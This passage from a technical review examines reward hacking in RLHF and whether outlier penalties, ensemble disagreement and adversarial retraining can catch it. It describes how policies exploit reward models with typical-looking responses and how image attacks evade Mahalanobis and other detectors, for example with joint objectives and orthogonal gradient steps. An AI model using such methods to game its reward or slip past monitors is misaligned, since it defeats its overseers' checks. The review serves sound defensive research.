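MOP can also miss a change that affects only a few features. If every response shifted by three standard deviations along one of 128 features, MOP would rise only from 1% to about 4%, because the other 127 features would still contribute most of the distance. A test of that feature alone, with the same 1% false-alarm rate, would flag about 66% of the responses. MOP is therefore least sensitive to the narrow exploits that a reward model's error in one direction might encourage.

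The comparison with other reward models has a related problem. To save money, the researchers judged reward hacking in several competing methods only by looking for outliers in InfoRM's feature space. This test favored the policy trained with IBL, because it was the only one trained to stay close to the reference set in that space. GPT-4's comparisons of response quality are better evidence, and they also favored IBL.

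### Evidence from outside the penalized features

GPT-4's preferences provide the main independent check, because they were not part of the reward or the penalty. The researchers used them to compare each policy with its starting model throughout training. Policies trained on a standard reward model improved and then got markedly worse, while those trained with InfoRM and IBL largely kept their gains. If IBL had pushed the policies into typical-looking exploits that GPT-4 could recognize, their performance in these comparisons should have worsened.

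Two other measures improved. GPT-4 flagged fewer responses for the three listed faults, and adding IBL shortened responses further in the Llama2-7B tests. The length result is useful because neither InfoRM nor IBL penalizes length directly.

However, the same version of GPT-4 both compared responses on AlpacaFarm and labeled the hacked ones, so the two measures may share its errors. The comparison prompt had GPT-4 choose the response most people would prefer, so a confident wrong answer could win. GPT-4's win rates also supported the choice of $\gamma = 0.1$, so this test, like the tuning in MBR-BoN, would probably have ruled out a penalty weight that caused obvious harm.

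The experiments with IBL did not use a gold reward model. Miao and colleagues used one in 2024, but only to test the bottleneck without IBL. Their gold model had 7 billion parameters, and the policy and largest proxy each had 1.4 billion. With a standard proxy, the gold score eventually fell while the proxy score rose, and the problem was worse when 25% of the training labels were wrong. With InfoRM, both scores kept rising. These results are good evidence for the bottleneck, but they do not show whether a policy can satisfy IBL and still lose true reward.

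### Penalizing the average response

Adversarial policy optimization (AdvPO), an earlier method from Zhang and colleagues, considers a range of plausible reward heads and trains the policy against the least favorable one. It needs only the last-layer features $h$ of an ordinary reward model. The features of all the responses in the preference data form the matrix

$$M = \epsilon I + \sum_i h_i h_i^\top$$

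where $\epsilon$ is a small constant. If $\hat w$ is the fitted reward head, the plausible heads $w$ are those with $\lVert w - \hat w\rVert_M \le b$. AdvPO then solves

$$\max_\pi \; \min_{\lVert w - \hat w\rVert_M \le b} \; \mathbb{E}_\pi[w \cdot h] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w \cdot h] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

The second term is the average reward of a set of acceptable reference responses, such as the answers that people preferred. Let $g$ be the policy's average feature vector minus that of the reference responses. The inner minimum has a simple solution:

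$$\hat w \cdot g - b\sqrt{g^\top M^{-1} g}$$

AdvPO's uncertainty penalty therefore depends on how far the average response has moved from the reference average, while IBL penalizes each response for its own distance. Suppose there is one feature, $M = 1$ and $b = 0.5$, and a policy writes two responses equally often, one with a feature value 3 above the reference average and the other 1 below it. A penalty on each response would subtract 1.5 from the first and 0.5 from the second, or 1 on average. AdvPO subtracts only 0.5 on average, because the average shift is 1. It lowers the first response's reward by 1.5 and raises the second's by 0.5, since the second response pulls the average back toward the reference.

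However, AdvPO does not require individual responses to look typical. A policy could write very unusual responses whose features deviate in opposite directions, leave the average unchanged, and incur no uncertainty penalty. If the reward model's errors are nonlinear in its features, responses in both directions could receive inflated rewards.

Like IBL's covariance, $M$ sums over individual responses rather than over the differences between compared responses, so it too can overstate how well the reward head has been tested on variation in topic.

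### AdvPO's results

Zhang and colleagues tested AdvPO in 2024 with LLaMA-7B policies and reward models, using 13-billion-parameter models for the gold reward. They mislabeled 30% of the training comparisons and removed the KL penalty to encourage reward hacking. On both Anthropic's dialogue data and summaries of Reddit posts, the gold reward rose and then fell with ordinary PPO but remained high with AdvPO.

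The uncertainty estimate also tended to rise as the gap between the proxy and gold rewards grew. On the summaries, it tracked this gap better than disagreement among three smaller reward models did. An ordinary reward model's features can therefore give some warning of hacking, even if outliers in them do not reliably identify individual hacked responses.

The researchers then trained reward models on real human preferences and compared the resulting policies on 200 dialogue prompts and 100 Reddit posts. GPT-4 judged each pair of responses in both orders. If its verdicts conflicted or it rated the pair a tie, three people voted. Each cell shows the percentages of wins, ties and losses for the method named first.

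| Comparison | Dialogue | Summaries |
|---|---:|---:|
| AdvPO against ordinary PPO | 31.0 / 49.0 / 20.0 | 75 / 7 / 18 |
| AdvPO against a penalty on each response | 36.0 / 39.5 / 24.5 | 67 / 3 / 30 |
| Penalty on each response against ordinary PPO | 33.5 / 39.5 / 27.0 | 50 / 20 / 30 |
| AdvPO against AdvPO without reference responses | 36.5 / 33.0 / 30.5 | 74 / 9 / 17 |

The third comparison is the closest to IBL, since it subtracts a similar distance from each response's reward, but it uses a standard reward model's features. The penalty helped on summaries, but on dialogue it won on only 13 more prompts than it lost, which could easily be due to chance.

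Much of AdvPO's advantage on summaries probably came from the reference responses, which are good examples of the desired output. AdvPO beat the version without them by 57 points, the same margin by which it beat ordinary PPO. It beat a version of PPO that also used reference responses by only 16 points, so the references may have contributed more than the uncertainty estimate did.

The researchers tried four values for the size of the uncertainty region and looked for one that kept the uncertainty stable and produced a high reward on held-out prompts. This procedure needs no gold reward model, so a developer could use it in practice. But in the tests with human preference data, both criteria came from the same reward model the policy was trained against. A policy that exploited that model with typical-looking responses could do well on both.

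## Responses close to the training data whose rewards are still unreliable

An outlier penalty is based on the assumption that a reward model is more accurate on responses near its reference data. Testing that assumption involves three quantities. Distance is how far a response lies from the reference data in some feature space. Disagreement is the spread of scores that several reward models give the same response. Reward error is the gap between a reward model's score and the true reward. Anyone with the models can compute distance and disagreement, but measuring error requires a trusted judge, so researchers often use disagreement as a substitute for error.

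Disagreement between reward models can be a misleading guide to the error in their average score. If a response has a true reward of 0 and two reward models score it 1.9 and 2.1, they nearly agree, but their average is too high by 2. Two models that score a response −1 and 3 disagree strongly, yet their average is exactly right if the true reward is 1.

### Closer responses with more disagreement

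In *Pessimism's Paradox*, Subramanyam Sahoo and three co-authors describe a case where distance fell while disagreement rose. They trained three policies from a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, using DPO on UltraFeedback, a public set of comparisons between chatbot responses. Each policy used a different value of the coefficient $\beta$. Higher values are more conservative and hold the policy closer to its starting model. They also trained three 1.7-billion-parameter reward models on random resamples of UltraFeedback.

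The researchers then trained each policy with reinforcement learning on GSM8K math problems. The training reward was the average score of the three reward models, and the true reward was the share of correct answers. The researchers measured cosine distance in one reward model's features, using a sample of UltraFeedback examples as the reference set. They measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the three scores.

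| $\beta$ | Distance from the data | Disagreement | Cumulative hacking damage |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0.310 | about 0.175 | 1.80 | 31.1 |
| 1.000 | in between | 2.03 | 43.0 |
| 2.379 | about 0.163 | 2.09 | 145.8 |

The rank correlation of $\beta$ is −1.00 with distance and +1.00 with disagreement, but each was computed from only three settings. Three values can be ranked in only six orders, so chance alone produces a perfect correlation, positive or negative, one time in three. The researchers report $p < 0.05$ for the correlation between $\beta$ and hacking damage, but an exact test can't give that result with three points, and a two-sided one would need at least five. They recommend at least three random seeds per setting for future studies but report only one result for each of their own settings.

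The distance fell only slightly, with the average response moving from about 34.4 degrees away from the centroid to about 33.2. It is unclear whether either angle is typical without a comparable figure for held-out UltraFeedback responses. The policies were solving mathematics problems, while the centroid is an average over general chatbot conversations.

The distance and disagreement figures may describe different responses. The published algorithm measures distance before reinforcement learning and disagreement at every step during it, so the extra disagreement could have appeared only after the policies had moved. The three runs also differed in more than their offline training, because the penalty that held each policy near its starting point during reinforcement learning grew with $\beta$.

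Some of the disagreement between reward models may not affect which response they prefer. *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty* (2024) compares ten reward models that were trained under identical conditions and score responses from 1 to 20. Their scores for the same response typically had a standard deviation of about 2. On reasoning questions, the gap between the better and worse responses' scores had a standard deviation of only about 0.3 across the models. Most of the variation came from some models scoring both responses higher than other models did.

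### The evidence of later reward hacking

The damage figures in *Pessimism's Paradox* are the closest the study comes to measuring reward error, but they depend on a fragile formula. At each step $t$, the researchers divide the average proxy reward and the average true reward by the size of their starting values and take the difference:

$$G(t) = \frac{\hat r(t)}{|\hat r(0)| + \varepsilon} - \frac{r^*(t)}{|r^*(0)| + \varepsilon}$$

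The damage is the sum of the positive values of $G$ over training. But $G$ was negative for most of training, so the usual sign of hacking was mostly absent. The researchers interpret the negative values as evidence that the proxy overestimated performance, but their formula implies the opposite.

With the lowest $\beta$, $G$ fell to about −3 million, probably because the formula divided by almost zero. The constant $\varepsilon$ is about 0.00000012, so if the first batch contained no correct answers, a later accuracy of 36% would make the second term about 3 million. In such a run, $G$ would be very negative whenever the policy got any answer right, and those steps would add nothing to the total damage. The low total for the least conservative policy may therefore be an artifact of the formula.

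The researchers argue that conservative training reduces the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its output is. They say the responses then crowd into a narrow region where the reward models disagree, and reinforcement learning exploits the models' errors there. However, entropy was nearly the same for all three policies, between 0.81 and 0.82, and the most conservative policy's entropy rose slightly during reinforcement learning. The researchers' proposition also has entropy falling as $\beta$ rises, but the proof in the appendix has it rising. In the conclusion, they attribute the hacking to responses outside the reward model's training distribution, although the measured distance had fallen.

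The study is therefore weak evidence that disagreement can be greater on responses closer to the data, and it doesn't show that those responses had larger reward errors. The AdvPO results of Zhang and colleagues are better evidence and suggest the opposite, since uncertainty computed from last-layer features tended to rise with reward error.

The research cited to support using the frozen encoder's features also shows how familiar responses can get wrong scores. In that research, refitting only a network's last layer on a small dataset without a misleading correlation made the network much more robust. The features were already good enough, but the last layer had weighted them wrongly. A reward head with the same fault could misjudge responses whose features are typical.

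### Disagreement on ordinary responses

Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, tested whether disagreement between reward models indicates a poor response. They relabeled a preference dataset using a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the gold judge, then trained two 8-billion-parameter reward models on the new labels, changing only the random seed that set the order of the data. The correlation between the two models' disagreement and the gold score was −0.05 on ordinary samples from the starting policy and −0.70 on responses from a policy trained to provoke disagreement.

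One reward model's scores were similar on the two sets of responses. A low gold score in the second set was therefore usually a sign that this model had overrated the response. (The researchers use the same symbol for plain disagreement and for a weighted difference that mostly reflects the second model's score, so it is unclear which one these correlations describe.)

The correlation of −0.05 is between disagreement and quality, so it doesn't measure how well disagreement predicts error. Suppose two reward models disagree about only two responses, one that their average overrates by 1 and one that it underrates by 1. Disagreement then identifies both errors, but it need not correlate with quality, because one response may be worse than average and the other better. A variance estimated from two scores is also very noisy. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* gives the relative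 error of a variance estimated from $K$ reward models as $\sqrt{2/(K-1)}$, which is 71% for five models and 141% for two.

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) compared the disagreement among reward models in an ensemble with the ensemble's error. They trained one reward model on a full set of human comparisons between summaries and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on part of the data, with labels drawn from that model, so they could calculate the error on every comparison. The rank correlation between disagreement and error was at most 0.36, and larger ensembles and larger models improved it only modestly. They suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all started from the same pretrained model.

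Later methods have done somewhat better on fixed datasets. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) found that ensembles and several other uncertainty estimates generally identified more reliable predictions than random selection did, though results varied by dataset. *RewardUQ* (2026) found that model size and starting weights mattered most, and that most earlier work could have benefited from starting with a model already tuned for reward modeling. Neither result shows that the estimates stay reliable once a policy trains against them.

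Bukharin and colleagues conclude that high disagreement between two reward models is a useful warning, but low disagreement provides little information about quality. They treated a response as suspicious only if its disagreement was at least 1.96 standard deviations above the average for the starting policy. If disagreement is roughly normally distributed, about 97.5% of that policy's responses fall below this threshold. Below it, a disagreement penalty mostly adds noise to the reward and does little to steer the policy away from overrated responses. If both reward models overrate the same kind of answer, a policy can produce more of those answers without exceeding the threshold.

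An outlier penalty has the same weakness if distance is informative only when it is large, because typical-looking exploits would then go unpenalized.

### Retraining a reward model on its failures

Bukharin and colleagues used high disagreement to find and correct errors. Their method, Adv-RM, trains an adversarial policy with reinforcement learning to write responses that one reward model scores well and another scores badly:

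$$R_{\text{adv}}(x,y) = \hat r_1(x,y) - \lambda\,\hat r_2(x,y) \quad \text{if } \hat r_1(x,y) > T(x)$$

Here $\hat r_1$ is the reward model under attack, and $T(x)$ is its average score for the starting policy's responses. Responses that score below $T(x)$ receive a much lower reward. The weight $\lambda$ was between 8 and 12, so a low score from the second model affected the reward far more than a very high score from the first.

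The attack worked on three leading reward models with 27 to 340 billion parameters. Human judges confirmed between 79% and 100% of the resulting failures. One reward model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, another to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the third to text without punctuation. The first two kinds of response would probably also be outliers in a sentence encoder's embeddings.

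To correct such errors in their own 8-billion-parameter reward models, the researchers added about 1,000 comparisons to the training data, each pairing a preferred ordinary response with a rejected adversarial one. This required no new human labels. They then trained a new reward model from scratch and attacked it again. After two rounds, the attack no longer succeeded.

Policies trained on the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps as those trained on a conventional one. In the experiments with a gold reward model, their best quality was only slightly higher, so the main benefit was longer training without hacking. Accuracy on ordinary comparisons barely changed. The overall RewardBench score rose from 83.3% to 84.0%, with a gain on difficult chat questions and a small loss on easier ones. Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial examples made the final policies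 worse, perhaps because the examples were too similar to one another. The whole procedure took about three times as much compute as standard RLHF.

Adv-RM can't find responses that both reward models overrate, as the researchers acknowledge. In *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, Pathmanathan and Huang instead use the reward model to guide the search for responses it misjudges, which may avoid the need for a second model to disagree. With both methods, retraining corrects the kinds of failure that the search found. *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, which covers reward models as well as models that search for and rank documents, reports that current adversarial training often fails to protect against other kinds of attack.

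### Why agreement cannot rule out an error

A short calculation by Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, separates what disagreement can detect from what it can't. Suppose that reward model $j$ gives a response the score

$$\hat r_j = r^* + c + u_j$$

where $c$ is an error that all $J$ models share and $u_j$ is an error specific to one of them. If these errors are independent and average to zero, the variance of the ensemble's average error and the expected disagreement (here the variance of the scores) are

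$$\mathrm{Var}(\text{average error}) = \mathrm{Var}(c) + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(u)}{J}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{disagreement}] = \frac{J-1}{J}\,\mathrm{Var}(u)$$

The shared error does not appear in the second formula, which gives the disagreement. If five models have a shared error variance of 1 and an individual error variance of 0.1, their disagreement is 0.08 and the variance of their average error is 1.02. If they instead have no shared error and an individual error variance of 1, their disagreement is ten times as high, at 0.8, but the variance of their average error is only 0.2.

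More sophisticated statistics on the same scores can't solve the problem. If the true reward of some responses were higher by any amount, and the models' shared error on them were lower by the same amount, every score would be the same. The scores alone therefore can't distinguish a good response from one that every model overrates. Telling them apart requires outside evidence, such as a correct answer or a human judgment.

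Afrin and Shihab also tested ensembles on GSM8K, with five reward models choosing among 32 responses to each problem. Averaging their scores gave slightly more correct choices than using one model. Subtracting a penalty for disagreement gave 13 correct choices on 120 test problems, compared with 12 for the plain average. The small language model that wrote the responses was right only 3% of the time, so the test had little chance of detecting a real difference.

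### Exploits that every member rewards

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) showed in *Helping or Herding?* how errors shared across reward models affect RLHF. They pretrained five language models with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model. This let them compare ensembles whose members differed in pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

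Both kinds of ensemble helped, but ensembles whose members had different pretraining helped more. When the largest of these reward models selected the best of several summaries, the chosen summary beat one from the starting policy 85.3% of the time with a single reward model, 87.3% with an ensemble whose members shared the same pretraining, and 90% with an ensemble whose members did not. Reward models with the same pretraining also tended to overrate the same responses. The two models in the Adv-RM correlation test shared their pretraining, as did the three in *Pessimism's Paradox*, so the disagreement among the models in each study probably understates the uncertainty in their rewards.

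Even the more varied ensembles failed to prevent some exploits. On helpfulness prompts, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in the preference data were lists. After RLHF, lists rose to about 50% of responses, both when the model was trained against the ensemble and when it was trained separately against three of its five members. On a summarization task, outputs became about twice as long.

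Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses, but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. There, a response's distance from the training data could reveal a problem that disagreement among the members misses.

The lists are a harder case for an outlier penalty. A single list would not look unusual, because about one in twelve reference responses is also a list. Only the frequency of lists changed, and a penalty that scores each response separately does not measure that. The change can also add little KL divergence. If the starting policy wrote lists 8% of the time, raising the share to 50% would add only about 0.6 nats. The researchers did not measure how much the lists reduced quality, but people's choices in the preference data gave no reason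 to favor them.

When used as the judge, a larger reward model trained on the same preferences detected less hacking than a general language model that had not been trained on them. A judge that shares the ensemble's errors can score an exploit as an improvement.

### Ensembles and judges since 2023

More recent experiments have combined models from different developers, but the models still share errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on the average verdict of four language models, from the Qwen, Llama, SmolLM and Mistral families. The policy's GSM8K accuracy rose and then fell, while the average verdict kept improving. One of the four evaluators was the policy itself, so the ensemble was not fully independent of it.

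Adding reward models to an ensemble does not remove a bias they all share. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that, with an ensemble of $n$ unbiased reward models, the resulting policy's true reward approaches the best achievable level at a rate of $1/\sqrt{n}$ as $n$ grows. If the models share a bias, the policy instead approaches the one that is best under the biased reward.

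Studies of language models used as judges give an idea of how large the overlap can be. These judges choose between responses or label them, so the figures may not carry over to reward models that give numerical scores. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, estimate the number of independent judges to which a panel is equivalent as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho}$$

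where $\rho$ is the average correlation between the judges' errors. Their ten publicly available judges had a correlation of 0.21, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5 independent ones. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found an even smaller effective number, about 2.2, for a panel of nine. All nine were wrong on 5.1% of the items, or 51 cases where independent errors would have produced fewer than one.

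More accurate judges can still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models and among models from the same developer. Hossain and colleagues tested GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each was right on 91–93% of comparisons, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and all three made the same mistake 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

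Combining six leading models with five weaker ones raised the effective number of judges from 1.9 to 3.8, but the mixed panel's majority vote was less accurate than that of GPT, Claude and Grok (91.5% compared with 93.3%).

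## Adversarial attacks on outlier detectors in image classification

Research on image classifiers shows that an optimizer can often optimize one network's score while passing an outlier detector, especially when the detector's score is part of the objective. In the experiment closest to the language-model case, the objective combines a classifier's score with a weighted Mahalanobis distance, so it has the same form as a penalized reward. However, altering an image differs from training a policy in several ways, some of which make an exploit harder and some easier.

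### Early attacks

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a network give a wrong output. By 2017, researchers had proposed many detectors for these inputs, on the theory that altered images differ measurably from natural ones. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten of these detectors and evaded all of them by tailoring the attack objective to each one.

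Out-of-distribution (OOD) detectors are meant to flag images unlike anything in the classifier's training data. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) tested the detector ODIN, which flags an image if the classifier's adjusted confidence in its best guess is low. Their classifier was trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, and ODIN's threshold accepted 95% of ordinary test images. ODIN caught more than 78% of unaltered images from other datasets. The researchers then altered such images until the classifier confidently assigned them to a randomly chosen class, changing no pixel value by more than 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. ODIN missed 97.4% of the altered images that came from ImageNet, a large photo collection.

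The attack did not need to target ODIN separately because it already aimed for high confidence, which ODIN uses to identify normal images. An outlier score separate from the reward avoids this particular weakness, since a high reward does not by itself make a response typical.

The results also depended on the starting images and the network. When the attack started from random noise, ODIN missed only 4.2% of the images with one network but nearly all of them with another. A second detector, which relied on a classifier trained to give low-confidence predictions on unfamiliar images, missed at most 47.5%. Removing the limit on pixel changes did not bring that figure close to 100%. Sehwag and colleagues suspect that this classifier's gradients gave the attack too little information.

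Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, attacked a Mahalanobis detector directly. They adjusted each image in ten steps, changing no pixel by more than 1/255 of its range. On CIFAR-10, the share of outliers that the detector accepted rose from 31% to 90%, averaged over six sets of outliers, and the AUROC fell from 0.885 to 0.325. These figures probably overstate the threat to an outlier penalty, because the researchers also altered ordinary images to make them look unusual, which an RLHF policy has no reason to do.

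Some altered images looked typical even though the attack made no attempt to evade the detector. When Chen and colleagues changed images only to fool the classifier, again by at most 1/255, the Mahalanobis detector flagged 7.1% of them, compared with the 5% of ordinary images it is designed to flag. *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection* (2026) reports a similar failure, with an AUROC of 0.515 for one detector's features. Genuine photographs that had only been JPEG-compressed were farther from the reference data than the attacked images were. An outlier penalty with the same fault would discourage harmless format changes more than exploits.

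Robust training can help outlier detectors withstand attacks. Chen and colleagues trained a classifier on attacked versions of both ordinary images and outliers. With ODIN, it had an AUROC under attack of 0.927 on CIFAR-10, but only 0.666 on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes. A developer could train an encoder in a similar way before freezing it, although the protection might not extend to kinds of change that weren't used in training.

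### Detectors built on large pretrained models

Better encoders do not remove the weakness. In *Adversarial vulnerability of powerful near out-of-distribution detection*, Fort (2022) attacked detectors based on a large vision transformer pretrained on millions of images and fine-tuned on CIFAR-100. The outliers came from CIFAR-10, whose photographs look similar but show different kinds of objects. Mahalanobis distance separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.980, compared with about 0.96 for people. Fort then altered 128 outliers by following the gradient of the outlier score for 30 steps. The table gives the AUROC before the attack and after changes of at most 1/255 per pixel value.

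| Outlier score | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Similarity to class names, using CLIP | 0.947 | below 0.10 |
| Classifier's confidence | 0.943 | 0.275 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.980 | 0.413 |
| Relative Mahalanobis distance | 0.971 | 0.718 |

In one case, altering a photograph of an airplane lowered its squared Mahalanobis distance from about 2,800 to about 600. Typical CIFAR-100 images score around 1,000, so the altered outlier scored as more typical than they did. A check for unusually low scores might have caught it.

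The relative Mahalanobis distance subtracts a background distance from the ordinary one. If $d_k$ is the Mahalanobis distance to class $k$ and $d_0$ is the distance to a single Gaussian distribution fitted to all the reference data, the score is

$$s_{\text{rel}} = \min_k\left(d_k^2 - d_0^2\right)$$

Suppose an attack lowers $d_k^2$ from 2,800 to 1,800 and $d_0^2$ from 2,500 to 1,600. The ordinary score falls by 1,000, but the relative score falls only from 300 to 200. This cancellation may explain the better result, since a change that makes an image more like the reference data in general should lower both distances.

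The advantage was much smaller on an easier task, where the outliers were photographs of house numbers. Under attack, the AUROC fell to 0.432 for the relative distance and 0.345 for the ordinary distance. The method would also need adapting for RLHF, because if all the reference responses form a single class, $d_k$ equals $d_0$ and the relative score is always zero. A developer would have to divide the responses into groups or use a broader collection of text as the background.

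Fort also averaged the outlier scores of two networks and attacked the average. With Mahalanobis distance, the ensemble's AUROC under attack was 0.687, compared with 0.561 and 0.549 for the networks on their own. With the relative distance, the ensemble's AUROC fell from 0.977 before the attack to 0.786 under it. Averaging and the relative distance both helped, and they worked best together, but a longer or better attack could lower these figures.

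The images in these tests only had to pass the detector, whereas a response in RLHF must also earn a high score from another network. *Deciphering the Definition of Adversarial Robustness for post-hoc OOD Detectors* (2024) notes that standard comparisons of OOD detectors leave out adversarial attacks. By contrast, *USAD* (2026), which concerns detectors for adversarial examples, tests its method against a joint objective that subtracts the detection statistic from the attack's loss.

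### A classifier's score and a Mahalanobis penalty

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) used a joint objective to study a failure that resembles reward hacking. Borji changed images so much that people could barely recognize them, while the classifier kept the original label with almost full confidence. Most attacks do the opposite, making a small change that causes the classifier to give the wrong label. The classifier's confidence corresponds to the reward model's score, and the image's recognizable content to true quality.

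Let $x$ be the original image, $y$ its correct label and $x'$ the altered image. The attack without a penalty minimizes the cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to $y$. Adding a Mahalanobis penalty gives an objective equivalent to

$$\max_{x'}\; \log p(y \mid x') - \lambda\, d_{\text{Maha}}(x') \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \lVert x' - x\rVert \ge \epsilon$$

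This has the same form as $r - \lambda s$. The constraint keeps the altered image at least a distance $\epsilon$ from the original. At each of 60 steps, the attack follows the gradient, clips pixel values to the valid range, and pushes the image back out if it is too close to the original. The main test used a distance of about 12, with pixel values between 0 and 1. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so the typical change was about 0.22 per value.

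Borji fitted the Mahalanobis detector to the features just before the final layer of ResNet-18, a standard image classifier, and chose a threshold that flags 5% of ordinary images not used in the fitting. Without the penalty, the detector flagged every altered image, while detectors based on the classifier's confidence flagged none. The Mahalanobis detector also flagged 98% of conventional adversarial images, unlike that of Chen and colleagues, perhaps because the attacks or the features differed.

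Even a very small penalty was enough to evade the detector:

| Penalty weight $\lambda$ | Images that kept their label | Flagged by the attacked detector | Flagged by a held-out detector |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 0.001 | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.02 | 99% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.05 | 77% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 16% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 | 11% | 0% | 0% |

Borji fitted the held-out detector to different images and concluded that an attacker needs to know only that a feature-distance detector is in use. This conclusion is too strong. Both detectors used features from the same network, which the attack had full access to, and two large samples of ordinary images should give similar means and covariances. The result shows that the attack did not rely on peculiarities of one sample, but it does not show that the images would pass a detector built on a different encoder.

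When the penalty covered only the features from ResNet-18's last layer, a detector on an earlier layer still flagged 22% of the altered images, down from 100% without the penalty. Penalizing distance in both layers reduced detection to 0% at both, and every image kept its label. An encoder left out of the penalty may therefore catch some exploits, but it could stop doing so once it is added to the training objective.

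The pattern was similar for a small vision transformer, although its detector was weaker to begin with, flagging only 43% of the unpenalized images. At $\lambda = 0.001$ it flagged none, with all labels still intact. Borji also describes a detector with a separate covariance matrix for each class that at first seemed immune to the attack. It flagged every altered image, but also 77% of new ordinary images. With a properly chosen threshold, its apparent robustness disappeared.

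### How the penalty guided the search past the detector

Without a penalty, the attack had no incentive to keep the image's features ordinary. The penalty supplied one, and its gradient also gave the attack exact directions for each pixel. If $z$ is the image's feature vector and $J$ is the matrix of derivatives of the features with respect to the pixels, the squared distance has the gradient

$$\nabla_{x'}\, d_{\text{Maha}}^2 = 2\, J^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z - \mu)$$

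Moving the pixels against this gradient brings the features back toward the reference mean $\mu$. Including the detector's score in the objective therefore provided information about how to make an image pass, whereas applying the score afterward as a threshold could only reject the image.

A weight of 0.001 was probably sufficient because the classifier's $\log p$ had almost stopped improving. The derivative of $\log p$ with respect to the correct class's logit is $1 - p$. When the classifier is 99.9% confident, it is only 0.001, so even a tiny penalty can determine the direction of the next step. Borji's attacks also rescale their gradients, so a weak signal can produce a full-sized step. A reward model's score need not level off in this way, so the useful range of $\lambda$ in RLHF could be very different.

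### What happened at large penalty weights

A heavy penalty did stop most of the attacks. At $\lambda = 1$, only 11% of the images kept their label, about what random guessing among ten classes would give. Borji attributes this to the penalty outweighing the requirement to stay far from the original image, but the measured distance barely changed, while the attack failed to preserve the label.

Exploits still existed at the larger weights where the attack failed, because the images found at $\lambda = 0.001$ would keep their labels and pass the detector at any weight. At larger weights, the attack either lost the label while reducing the Mahalanobis distance further or got stuck before finding such images. A better search might have succeeded. In a network that Borji had trained to resist conventional attacks, about 53% of the images kept their label even at larger weights.

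In the two-variable example, by contrast, a heavier penalty lowered the true reward because the encoder did not capture a variable that affected it. Borji's penalty acts on the same features that determine the classifier's label, so it can interfere with both the exploit and visible outliers. Either result is possible in RLHF, depending on how closely the encoder's features match the reward model's.

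### Whether the penalized images were still unrecognizable

Borji tested whether people could recognize the altered images but reports results only for images made without the penalty, which leaves an important gap. In 23 judgments of those images at a distance of 12, the five participants identified the object correctly 9% of the time and chose "cannot tell" 78% of the time. For the penalized images, Borji reports the pixel distance, the label and the detection rates, but not whether people could recognize the object.

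Pixel distance is a poor measure of whether an object is still recognizable. Raising every pixel value by 0.22 also moves an image by about 12 units, yet the object usually remains easy to recognize. The penalty might have steered the attack toward such changes, which would correspond to an outlier penalty that works as intended. Many of the penalized images were probably still badly degraded, but the experiment doesn't establish how many.

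The result is therefore strong evidence that an optimizer can satisfy both a classifier and a distance penalty, even when it must change the image a lot, but weaker evidence that true quality stays low when it does so.

### Attacks without a fixed penalty weight

A fixed $\lambda$ can make an attack less effective, because progress on one term may undo progress on the other. Bryniarski, Hingun and colleagues (2021), in *Evading Adversarial Example Detection Defenses with Orthogonal Projected Gradient Descent*, avoid this by working on the classifier and the detector in separate steps. Let $g_c$ be the gradient for fooling the classifier and $g_d$ the gradient of the detector's score. Removing the part of $g_c$ that lies along $g_d$ gives

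$$g_c^{\perp} = g_c - \frac{g_c \cdot g_d}{\lVert g_d\rVert^2}\, g_d$$

If $g_c = (1, 1)$ and $g_d = (0, 1)$, for example, the corrected step is $(1, 0)$. A small step in that direction helps fool the classifier and leaves the detector's score almost unchanged, so it resembles a move in an encoder-blind direction. The method reduced the classifiers' accuracy to 0% against four leading detection defenses, which detected none of the attacks. RLHF training lacks this advantage because it normally uses a fixed weighted sum of the reward and the outlier penalty.

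A theoretical result also gives reason to doubt that a detector can catch every exploit. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) proves that a detector robust to changes of size $\epsilon$ can be turned into a classifier similarly robust to changes of size $\epsilon/2$. Given an altered image, the new classifier searches everything within $\epsilon/2$ of it for an image that the detector accepts, and uses that image's label. If the altered image is within $\epsilon/2$ of a clean original, the search can find at least the original. Anything else it finds lies within $\epsilon$ of the original, so a robust detector would accept it only if its label is correct.

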